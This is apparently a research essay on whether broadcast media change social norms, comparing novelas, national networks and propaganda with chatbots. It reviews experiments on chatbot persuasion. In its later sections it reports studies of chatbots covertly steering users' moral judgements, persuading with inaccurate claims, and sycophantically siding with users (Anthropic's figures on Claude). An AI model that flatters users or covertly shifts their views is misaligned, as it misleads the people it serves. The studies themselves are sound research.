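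Norms may also sustain themselves once enough people follow them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the reasoning in 1978 using thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of other people who must do something before that person will do it too. In a village of 100 couples, for example, couples might differ in how many others must choose a small family before they do.

| Number of couples | They have a small family |
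|---|---|
| 10 | Whatever others do |
| 40 | If at least 30 couples in the village do |
| 30 | If at least 50 couples do |
| 20 | Never |

At first only 10 couples have small families, and nobody else joins them. A serial then persuades 20 of the 40 couples in the second row to have small families whatever their neighbours do. That makes 30, so the other 20 join and the total reaches 50. The 30 couples in the third row then join, which makes 80. Even if viewers forget the serial completely after it ends, they still see 80 small families around them, so none of the 70 couples who joined changes back. If the serial had persuaded 15 couples, five fewer, the total would have stopped at 25 and returned to 10 once the serial ended.

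Thresholds would explain why some broadcasts have lasting effects and others don't, but hardly anyone has tested this. If thresholds mattered, the change should spread to people who never saw the programme and could keep growing after it ended. Communities should also tend to split into those where nearly everyone changed and those where almost nobody did. In Burkina Faso, the family planning campaign seems to have spread little to women without radios, and in Italy the effect was concentrated in the age groups that watched the most television. Both findings fit individual change better than a threshold. The Klan chapters depended on members attracting other members, but they also had recruiters and leaders, so they are not evidence that a norm can persist without an organisation to maintain it.

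The evidence best supports the explanation that changes last a long time when something keeps renewing them. Older Italians kept watching Mediaset, the Klan kept recruiting, and the effects of CNN faded when Fox News viewers who had been paid to watch it went back to Fox News. Exposure in early childhood is the next best supported explanation, but the evidence for it comes from one country. To find out whether norms can last without renewal, researchers would have to broadcast a serial in randomly chosen villages, stop it, and return years later to ask people what they think their neighbours approve of. None of the studies of long persistence asked people this.

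## Does it matter that one broadcaster reaches almost everyone?

Media effects seem to last longest when something keeps renewing them, and a network that most of a country watches can renew its message every evening. The evidence only partly supports the idea that such a network is also better at changing norms in the first place, because "monopoly" refers to several different things.

### Reach, rivals and control

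A broadcaster can dominate through its reach, the share of people who receive its programmes, or because it has no rivals to contradict it on air. A single owner or government may also control the programmes of one or several broadcasters.

These advantages don't always occur together. Globo's novelas reached most of Brazil, but from the early 1980s the network competed with SBT. RTLM had few rivals in the first weeks of the Rwandan genocide, but only about a fifth of the population could receive it. In Peru in the 1990s, viewers could choose between several private channels with different owners, but the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos bribed most of those owners to support the president. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido studied his records and found that a television owner typically received about a hundred times as much as a politician. *Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and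 Prat, 2019) cites this work as evidence that governments can take over a media industry more easily when it is concentrated.

Wide reach, a lack of rivals and control over content could each affect norms in a different way. Wide reach exposes more people to a message and lets them assume that their neighbours have heard it too. A lack of rivals means that no other broadcaster contradicts the message. Control ensures that all the programmes promote the same thing, which wide reach alone does not. For example, Globo's writers criticised machismo even though a conservative military government promoted the network.

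### Shares of attention

Regulators usually measure concentration by market share, which can hide how much people depend on one source. In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission tried to combine different media in one index, with weights such as 33.8% for broadcast television and 20.2% for newspapers. It counted every outlet within a medium equally. An appeals court struck the index down for "irrational assumptions and inconsistencies". In *Media Power*, Prat (2015) proposed starting from individual voters instead.

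A source's attention share for one voter is one divided by the number of sources that voter follows, or zero if the voter doesn't follow it. Its overall attention share, *a*, is the average across all voters. Prat then imagines an owner who cares only about electing candidate A, and voters who take the news at face value and never abandon a biased source. If honest reporting would give candidate B a share *s* of the vote, the owner's bias cuts it to (1 − *a*)*s*. The owner can therefore hold B to a tie when (1 − *a*)*s* = 1/2. B's lead under honest reporting would have been 2*s* − 1, so the largest lead the owner can erase is

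power = *a*/(1 − *a*)

A source with a third of all attention could erase a lead of 50 points, turning a 75–25 defeat into a tie.

Two channels with very different audiences can have the same attention share. Suppose that in one case everyone follows channel X and one other source, and that in another case half the people follow only channel Y and the other half never watch it. Both channels have an attention share of one-half. Suppose also that 80% of honest news items favour candidate B, and that the biased channel reports only items favouring A.

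| | Channel X: half of everyone's attention | Channel Y: all the attention of half the people |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% | 50% |
| Attention share | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B's vote if each voter remembers one news item | 40% | 40% |
| B's vote if each voter remembers very many items | 0% | 50% |

If each voter remembers one item, half of X's audience remembers a biased item and votes for A. The other half remembers an honest item, and 80% of them vote for B. Y produces the same result, because its whole audience votes for A and 80% of the other voters vote for B.

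Only 40% of the items that X's audience sees favour B, so if voters remember many items and go with the majority, everyone votes for A. Y still wins over its own audience, but the other half of the country sees honest news and votes for B. Reach therefore matters more when people follow the news closely. X's advantage depends on voters failing to notice that one of their two sources is biased, and a voter with two sources can notice bias more easily than a voter with one.

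Prat's measure adds up the choices of separate voters, so it leaves out one reason people follow a norm, which is that they expect others to follow it. Everyone in X's audience can assume that the neighbours have seen the same programme, but someone who watches Y can assume this of only half of them. If people will speak up or have a smaller family only when most of their neighbours agree, X could change their behaviour when Y does not, even if each viewer is equally persuaded.

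### How much power the largest broadcasters have

Kennedy and Prat calculated attention shares from a 2017 online survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries, who ticked the news sources they had used in the past week. The leading organisation had about 12% of attention in the average country. The BBC had 34%, the highest share in the study. By Prat's formula, the BBC could erase a lead of about 52 points if every viewer were naive, and about 9 points if a quarter were.

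These figures are upper limits on influence. The survey also counted a source someone glanced at once the same as one they watched for hours. When Prat adjusted his American estimates to match the measured effect of Fox News, he had to assume that 91% of voters were immune to manipulation. The largest company, News Corp, could then have swung a presidential election with a probability of about 9%. Without that adjustment, it could have erased a lead of 22 points.

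Concentration also differs between people in the same country. On average, a high-income man with a graduate degree follows about twice as many news sources as a low-income woman with no college degree. A country can have dozens of outlets while many of its poorer citizens rely on one or two. Relying on so few outlets might help explain why Globo's effect on births was largest among women with little schooling. In India, though, cable had its largest effects on women with some schooling.

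### Russia's one independent channel

During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared areas with and without the signal. They argue that access to it was close to accidental once they controlled for known local characteristics. NTV lowered the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

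The government party's loss was more than ten times the 0.4 to 0.7 points that Fox News added to the Republican vote. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that NTV persuaded a smaller share of its viewers than Fox News did. NTV had the larger effect on votes because its signal brought in far more new viewers than a place on cable brought Fox News.

An earlier version of the study, published by Enikolopov and colleagues in 2009, has better evidence that rival news sources matter. NTV had less effect on people who used other sources of political news or knew more about politics. It had more effect on retired people, who watched much more television. Prat's measure would predict this, although people who use several sources probably differ in other ways from those who don't.

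### State television in Poland, with and without a rival

In Poland, some places that received government propaganda on television also had a free independent channel, and others did not. The nationalist party Law and Justice (PiS) won power in 2015 and made the public network TVPolska support the government and the Catholic Church. The private network TVN remained critical of both, while a third network, Polsat, gradually became less critical of the government. Grosfeld, Madinier and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Independent Media, Propaganda, and Religiosity* that 90% of municipalities could receive TVPolska and 71% could receive TVN and Polsat.

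The study measured churchgoing from the Church's own records. On one Sunday every October, parishes count everyone who attends mass and everyone who takes Communion. The study covers 2,478 municipalities from 2009 to 2019 and compares places where reception differed because of terrain. Before 2015, churchgoing was declining at a similar rate in places with and without the independent channels. Afterwards it kept declining where people could watch those channels, but where they couldn't, the decline in mass attendance slowed by 28% and the decline in Communion reversed.

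| Available television | Decision | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, watched instead of state television | Not to attend mass | 11.5% |
| Independent, watched instead of state television | Not to take Communion | 17.0% |
| State, with no free independent channel | To attend mass | 4.6% |
| State, with no free independent channel | To take Communion | 2.3% |

State television had an effect where it had no free rival, but it persuaded a smaller share of people than the independent channels did. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because it is easier to stop going to mass than to start, and attendance was in a long decline that the independent channels reinforced. Still, the rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that a monopoly makes propaganda irresistible. Access to the independent channels had no significant effect on the vote for PiS, so the findings about churchgoing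 may not carry over to party loyalty.

Churchgoing is closer to a social norm than voting, because neighbours can see who comes to mass. The attendance counts can't show whether Poles changed their own beliefs or their idea of what the neighbours expected. In a separate online experiment, Grosfeld and colleagues told randomly chosen adults about sexual abuse by priests or about favours exchanged between PiS and the Church. Both lowered trust in religious institutions, and the effects were still present two to four weeks later. They were larger among people who watched state television, supported PiS or lived in rural areas and small towns. These people had apparently been hard to reach because they rarely encountered such news, and many changed their answers once they did.

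Viewers also moved away from the captured network, which Prat's worst case rules out. The main news programmes on TVPolska and TVN had equal ratings until 2015, but by 2019 TVN's had 21% of prime-time viewers and TVPolska's had 15.7%. Grosfeld and colleagues cite a similar finding from Venezuela, where viewers left a channel after the government took it over and watched an opposition channel more. Control of one broadcaster is therefore worth less to a government when viewers can switch to another.

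### When the audience is hostile

A broadcaster with very wide reach also reaches people who dislike it. In the 2000s, about a decade after the war between Serbs and Croats, many Croats near the border listened to Serbian public radio, mostly for its non-political programmes. The station was nationalistic and meant for listeners in Serbia. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-border media and nationalism*, found that extreme nationalist parties won more votes in Croatian villages with reception, and that these villages had more ethnically offensive graffiti. In a laboratory experiment, hearing the radio made Croats more hostile to Serbs.

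Serbian nationalists almost certainly did not want to help Croatian nationalists. The Serbian station had no reason to consider how Croats would react, and Croats kept listening because they liked its other programmes. The backlash in Latin America against new telenovelas with gay characters also came after the programmes reached a general audience.

Listeners can also react against a state monopoly. The economist Maja Adena and her colleagues (2015) studied radio in Germany, where the Nazi government controlled all broadcasting after 1933. Antisemitic broadcasts increased hostile acts against Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced them where antisemitism had historically been low. Listeners kept the opinions they already held, even with no opposing voices on the air. Comparing places with better and worse reception can't show what the regime achieved in the whole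 country, though, since it also used schools, newspapers and terror.

### What happened when viewers got a choice

The political scientist Markus Prior argued in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) that cable television divided the American audience by taste. When the three main networks all showed news in the early evening, people who just wanted to watch television watched the news, and many learned about politics that way. Cable offered films and sport at the same hour, and people who preferred entertainment stopped watching the news. People who liked news could now watch it all day.

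Average knowledge of politics therefore need not fall, but the gap between people who prefer news and people who prefer entertainment widens. Prior's surveys supported this. Among people with cable or internet access, those who preferred news knew more about politics and were more likely to vote, and the gap was much smaller among people without access. Cable subscribers chose to subscribe, so they may have differed from other people in ways the surveys did not record, which could explain part of the pattern.

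His argument applies to norms too. A network with few competitors can show a divorced heroine to viewers who would never have chosen a programme about divorce. When there are a hundred channels, most of her viewers may already sympathise with her. A drama made for them can reinforce their views but is less likely to reach people who disagree.

Audiences have kept splitting up since Prior wrote. In Poland, the share of prime-time viewers who watched one of the three main news programmes fell from 84% in 2009 to 52% in 2019, partly because free, cable and online entertainment expanded. In the United States, streaming accounted for 44.8% of television viewing in May 2025, according to the ratings company Nielsen, slightly more than broadcast and cable combined. YouTube alone accounted for about 12.5% of all television viewing.

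However, a large platform does not necessarily send everyone the same message. Kennedy and Prat found that Facebook was among the three most powerful news organisations in 14 of the 36 countries they studied, but its users did not all see the same posts. YouTube's share of viewing is likewise spread across millions of videos. A platform can have the reach and central control of an old network without giving its users reason to believe that everyone else is watching the same thing. A chatbot's market share, too, does not show that its users receive a common message.

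### Does concentration amplify norm change?

A broadcaster that reaches more people can clearly have a larger total effect, as NTV did. Competing broadcasters probably reduce the effect on each viewer, judging by Russians who had other news sources and Poles who could watch TVN. But no study has randomly varied the number of competitors, and the Brazilian comparison of Globo with SBT is too imprecise to help.

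The published cases may also overstate the importance of concentration. Most come from countries where a few stations dominated and researchers could detect large changes when a signal arrived. In a divided audience, each programme's effect is so small that a study may miss it. DellaVigna and Kaplan needed more than 9,000 towns to detect the effect of Fox News. According to Prat, a study of American newspapers from 1869 to 2004 ruled out even moderate effects on party vote shares when partisan papers opened or closed. Competition may explain this, or readers may have chosen papers they already agreed with.

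Competition can also start a change in norms. In Indian villages, women with some schooling reported more autonomy soon after cable ended the state broadcaster's monopoly and brought serials about educated city women who worked. A dominant broadcaster's influence on norms therefore depends on whether it challenges or supports what its audience already does. A monopoly that supports existing norms may delay change.

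## What has been measured of chatbots' influence on moral views?

A typical Globo novela had 60 to 80 million viewers. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. It had 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI's own announcements, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Researchers have run experiments on how talking to a chatbot affects people's opinions. Because they assigned participants at random, these experiments have a better basis for comparison than most of the broadcast studies had. But in most of them, researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, and most people use chatbots for other purposes.

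### What people ask chatbots

ChatGPT's share of the market depends on what analysts count. The table gives two estimates for September 2026 or the three months ending then.

| Chatbot | Share of browser visits | Share of website and app sessions, six chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 25.0% | 5% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4% |
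| Grok | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 1.5% | Not included |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The browser figures come from the analytics firm Similarweb and exclude mobile apps, as Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) notes. By that measure, ChatGPT's share has fallen from 71.8% in October 2025. The marketing agency Graphite included apps, and the Russian report *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) gives its estimates for all six chatbots. Graphite estimated about 61 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). That is ten times the number of browser visits, so most use of ChatGPT probably happens in the app. Neither estimate shows how many people use more than one chatbot.

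Few conversations are mainly about morality. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined one million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, or about 639,000 after the researchers kept only one per user. In roughly 6% of those, people asked what they should do in their own lives. About a quarter of these requests concerned health and another quarter careers, followed by relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Ethics was a separate category but not one of the four largest, so it was the main subject of well under 1% of all conversations. But moral questions, such as what a person owes a partner or a parent, also come up in the other categories.

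If the same 6% applied to ChatGPT's weekly users, about 70 million people a week would be asking it for personal guidance. This is only a guess, because Claude's users are not representative of ChatGPT's. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as ChatGPT's leading uses, but gives no figure for personal or moral advice. Practical guidance is a much broader category. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts it at around 29% of use, and about a third of that is tutoring.

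### Five minutes with a moral chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgements directly in 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was 23. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, a man loudly telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful, or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was on a scale from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts again.

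The chatbot discussed four of the acts with participants. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" but told it to influence the rating without revealing in which direction. If the participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating circumstances, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If the rating was below 5, it raised aggravating ones, such as irreversible harm. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, participants chatted with a second chatbot about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Both chatbots ran on a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. ByteDance's own chatbot, Doubao, has over 150 million weekly users and appears in neither of the market estimates above.

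| What the chatbot did | People | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about a neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants moved in whichever direction the chatbot pushed them, by about 1.25 points towards strictness and half a point towards leniency. The strict row has fewer people because 21 of the 47 had rated none of their four acts below 5. The effect on views about punishment was weaker. Overall, these shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversation, but the shift was gone two weeks later.

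### Did the effect grow?

Teng and colleagues report that the effect persisted for two weeks and strengthened, but the ratings don't show that it strengthened. The claim of growth rests on Cohen's d, which expresses a change in standard deviations. In the abstract, d ranges from 0.735 to 1.576 straight after the conversation and from 1.038 to 2.069 two weeks later (the main text gives the last figure as 2.269). Neither of the changes in ratings over those two weeks was statistically significant. In the lenient condition, ratings fell by a further 0.17, the same amount as in the neutral condition. A common way to calculate d is to divide the change by the average spread of the ratings at the two times. For the strict condition, this gives about 0.95 both straight after the conversation and two weeks later.

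Regression to the mean makes it harder to tell whether the effect persisted. People who rate the same act twice rarely give the same answer, and those who chose an extreme rating the first time tend to choose a more moderate one the second time. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is the direction extreme ratings would tend to move without it.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral condition into acts that a participant had first rated above 5 and acts rated below 5. Immediately after the conversation, ratings had changed significantly only for the acts the chatbot had discussed, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. This narrowed the gap the chatbot had opened, though Teng and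 colleagues take it as evidence that the persuasion lasted. They do not report how the gap between these matched groups at two weeks compared with the gap at the start, which would show how much of the effect persisted.

The neutral chats are also a weak comparison. Participants might change their ratings just from spending five minutes thinking about why a manager might promote his niece, whatever the chatbot argues, and a chat about cats gives them no reason to think about him. A better comparison would be a chat about the same act in which the chatbot doesn't push in either direction.

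Participants may also have changed their answers because they sensed that the researchers expected it. They rated an act, talked about it and rated it again within minutes, so they could have guessed the purpose. Teng and colleagues argue that participants were unaware of the influence because they found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still find it pleasant. The second chatbot also had nothing to convince anyone of. The follow-up is more reassuring because participants answered a short questionnaire from a link two weeks later, with no conversation just before it.

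The paper's title refers to "human moral values", but the experiment covered only eight minor misdeeds. The researchers picked acts that a pilot group had rated near the middle of the scale, so that opinion could move either way. People may hold firmer views on questions their families and religion have taught them how to answer. The sample was also small, and the strict result depends on only 26 people. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot with secret instructions can move young adults' judgements of minor wrongs for at least a few minutes, and weaker evidence that the effect lasts two weeks. An independent team would need several hundred participants and a better comparison to settle whether it lasts that long.

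### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Experiments on political opinions have been much larger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. The other party, assigned at random, was either a person or one of several recent chatbots, and participants were not told which. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

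The chatbots moved opinion by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. No group of humans matched them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | Chatbots' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

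The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues. Before the second round, they practised against the chatbot that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They became slightly more persuasive, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The chatbots seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they supplied more information. The researchers had instructed them to do so, having found this the most effective approach in an earlier study, published in 2025. The chatbots wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made a chatbot write messages as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable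 claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and artificial, the average number of claims accounted for most of the differences in persuasiveness. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A chatbot raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The fundraisers had worked for a firm that used to collect for the charity.

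Participants eager to please the researchers might agree with anyone who argued for a proposal. That could inflate the measured effects of both the chatbots and the human persuaders, but it can't explain the chatbots' lead because it would help both equally. Participants were also paid to sit through a conversation meant to change their minds, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention is difficult to get outside a paid survey.

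### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people, about two-thirds of the original participants, rated the same proposals five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. About 14% of the chatbots' effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'. In the charity experiment, people received a second £1 about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to a chatbot or a fundraiser gave no more than those who had not.

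This follow-up is the most informative evidence so far on how long chatbots' effects last, although the researchers did not register it in advance. An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to be mere politeness towards the researchers. It also outlasted the effect of the Texas campaign advertisements, which faded within a week. But a two-point shift is small, and two measurements can't show whether the effect shrank gradually or mostly disappeared in the first few days.

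Earlier chatbot experiments followed people for only one or two months. In the best known, from 2024, Costello and colleagues used a chatbot to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not significantly recovered after two months. The model they used is now outdated, and the experiment concerned claims of fact. A person who learns a specific reason to doubt a conspiracy theory may keep that reason, but someone who hears one side of a policy debate will probably hear the other side later.

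Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by chatbots may be more durable than influence from other people, because conformity to other people's opinions typically lasts about three days. Their experiment did not test this, since it included no human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two and found that chatbots' effects were somewhat more durable than people's but mostly temporary.

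### Why people follow moral advice

Each additional claim seems to make a political argument more persuasive, but advice about everyday dilemmas may work differently. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked 189 British adults about choices between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, a man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Every participant read four sentences of advice generated by ChatGPT, but some believed a philosopher had written them. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read unselfish advice. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

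In a second experiment, 490 people first tried a chatbot that gave either sensible advice or nonsense, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. They rated the nonsensical chatbot far worse, but its later advice on the laptop or a used car shifted their answers just as much as the sensible chatbot's did. In a third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than a recommendation without reasons, though absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

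Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough, one answer at a time. All three experiments used ChatGPT's 2024 model or advice attributed to a chatbot of that kind, so the results are weak evidence of how persuasive current chatbots are. But the deference is a tendency of the readers, and may well persist with newer models. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found something similar among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the artificial advice. When a norm depends on trust in its source, such as one taught by clergy or elders, a stranger's advice should count for less. These results suggest that people may discount such advice less than they think they do.

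### Chatbots without instructions to persuade

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which side the chatbot argued. An ordinary user gets whatever slant the company's training has left in the model, and may never ask about politics or morals. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that ordinary political conversations with chatbots can also shift people's views. One, by Yousefi and Madsen, examined chatbots that nobody had prompted to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the internet. Part of what looks like persuasion in ordinary use may therefore be people learning things they could have found elsewhere.

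Chatbots can also influence people who only want help with their writing. Teng and colleagues describe an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes to social issues, even when users had been warned about the bias. Warnings may fail here because users are concentrating on finishing a text and don't treat the suggestions as arguments. The experiment shows that a biased assistant could shift attitudes, but it doesn't measure how biased popular assistants are.

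### Flattering agreement

A sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that agrees with its users too readily, would have a different effect from one that argues for its own position. In the Anthropic study, an automated grader assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave praise only where it was due. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. By a rough calculation, about a third of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships.

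Claude often agreed with users that the other person in a quarrel was in the wrong, after hearing only the user's side. Users pushed back against its answers 21% of the time in relationship conversations, compared with 15% on other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't. Anthropic trained later models on invented conversations of this kind. In tests built from real conversations that had gone badly, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, though other changes between the two models may have contributed.

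These figures come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and another Claude model did the grading. They describe only what Claude wrote, and Anthropic says it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. It cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which found that people are very likely to adopt chatbots' guidance. But people can follow advice they already agreed with, so adopting it does not by itself show a change of mind.

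If flattery affects judgements, it should mostly strengthen opinions people already hold, as Klapper thought the mass media did. A husband and wife could describe the same argument to the same chatbot and each come away more certain of being right. The average in opinion surveys would not change, because the two shifts would cancel out. Researchers would have to measure how confident people are, or how willing they are to apologise, to detect the effect.

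### Do users become more alike?

Millions of people who consult the same few models could also start to think and write more alike. Sourati and colleagues (2026) argue in a review that language models make human expression and thought more uniform, and Teng and colleagues share the concern.

The Hong Kong experiment shows what convergence would look like, because the chatbot pushed strict participants towards leniency and lenient ones towards strictness. Among the 26 people who were pushed in both directions, acts they had first rated low and acts they had first rated high were 4.3 points apart before the conversations and 2.7 points apart afterwards. Some of the narrowing was regression to the mean, and the rest happened because the researchers had told the chatbot to push towards the middle. A chatbot that gives balanced answers by default might have the same effect without being told to,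 but this experiment can't show that.

Similar wording is easier to find but harder to interpret. Chatbots write a growing share of social media posts, according to work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Posts may therefore come to share phrases because people are pasting in a chatbot's sentences, not because they have adopted its vocabulary, let alone its opinions. Unscripted speech would be a better test of whether people have adopted the vocabulary, since speakers have to absorb a word before they use it, but they can do so without changing their minds.

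### Perceived norms and repeated use

The studies by Teng, Hackenburg, Landes and their colleagues measured personal beliefs but not perceived norms. This is a serious gap for research on social norms, because chatbots regularly make claims about other people. Someone who asks whether it is normal to skip a cousin's wedding gets an answer about what others do and approve of, even if the chatbot offers no opinion of its own. In Saudi Arabia, accurate information of that kind changed what husbands did. To show whether such answers are changing a whole population's idea of what is normal, a survey would need to ask the same questions about perceived norms over several years and record how much each person uses chatbots. Self-selection would complicate the results, as it did for television.

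The experiments also usually tested one conversation on each subject, while many people talk to a chatbot every day. Researchers can't work out the effect of repeated use from a single conversation. Suppose the 12.9-point effect on policy opinions shrank by about 17% a month, reaching 1.9 points after ten months. If the effects added up, someone who had one such conversation a month on the same issue would eventually shift by more than 70 points on a 100-point scale, which is absurd. Either most of the effect disappears soon after the conversation, or later conversations add much less than the first. These possibilities have very different implications for a daily user.

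Longer trials are feasible. In 2025 Fang and colleagues published a longitudinal randomised study of extended chatbot use, although it examined psychosocial effects rather than moral views. A similar trial could randomly assign people to one of two versions of a chatbot that answer moral questions differently, and let them use it as they normally would for six months. The researchers would then ask participants what they think is right and what they believe their neighbours think is right. They would have to ask again some months after everyone had returned to the same version, to find out how much of any difference remained.

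## Which features of the broadcast cases would a widely used chatbot amplify or change?

A widely used chatbot has some of the features that helped broadcasters change norms and lacks others. The table compares nine of these features. The last column is a judgement, because the chatbot experiments tested private opinions on single issues and none tracked how a norm changed across a whole society.

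| Feature | Broadcast cases | Chatbot | Probable effect on norm change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One country or region | Over a billion people a week | Stronger |
| Hours of exposure | Most evenings for months | Many short sessions, few about how to live | Weaker on any one norm |
| Sameness of content | One episode for everybody | Varied replies from the same defaults | Weaker, unless the defaults lean one way |
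| Story and role models | Characters live with their choices | Advice about the user's own case | Unclear |
| Attachment | One-sided, to characters | The chatbot replies | Stronger for advice, weaker against prejudice |
| Shared audience | Viewers know others are watching | Private | Weaker where people must act together |
| Replies fitted to the user | None | In every conversation | Entrenches differences |
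| Who starts the exchange | The broadcaster | The user | Fewer people reached, more of them undecided |
| Rival sources | Often few | Other chatbots, the web, friends | Weaker, if the rivals really differ |

### Reach, hours and sameness

ChatGPT has at least 15 times as many weekly users as a typical Globo novela had viewers, but its reach on a particular norm is limited to the users who bring the subject up or come across it in an answer about something else. Everyone who watched a novela saw the heroine leave her husband, while most people who use ChatGPT in a given week won't ask it about marriage.

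Hours of exposure shrink for the same reason. Graphite estimates that ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in September, or about 50 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. If 6% of those were requests for personal guidance, as among Claude's users, the average user would make three such requests a month, while a novela that airs six nights a week has about 25 episodes in that time. But people attend closely to an answer they asked for, and a 14-minute typed conversation moved opinions on British policy by about 13 points, at least briefly.

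Two users who ask a chatbot about leaving a marriage will get different replies, but the same company trained the model to handle such questions in a certain way. OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), calls this starting behaviour a default. Users can change a default, including the point of view an answer takes, by instructing the model. Most people probably don't, so a default is more like a broadcast than any single conversation is.

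The companies' own statements about influence mostly concern these defaults. In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the interviewer Tucker Carlson that he lost most sleep over "very small decisions" about how a model behaves, because it talks to hundreds of millions of people, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He had already warned in *The Gentle Singularity* about "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people". *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, similarly says that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society". Anthropic therefore wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives and avoid "a homogenization of views".

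These statements are based on multiplying a small effect by a large number of users, not on measurements, and a company that warns about its product's influence is also advertising the product. The argument is still sound, though limited. A slight slant in a chatbot's default answer would reach everyone who asks about the subject, and no individual user could notice it.

### Stories, characters and attachment

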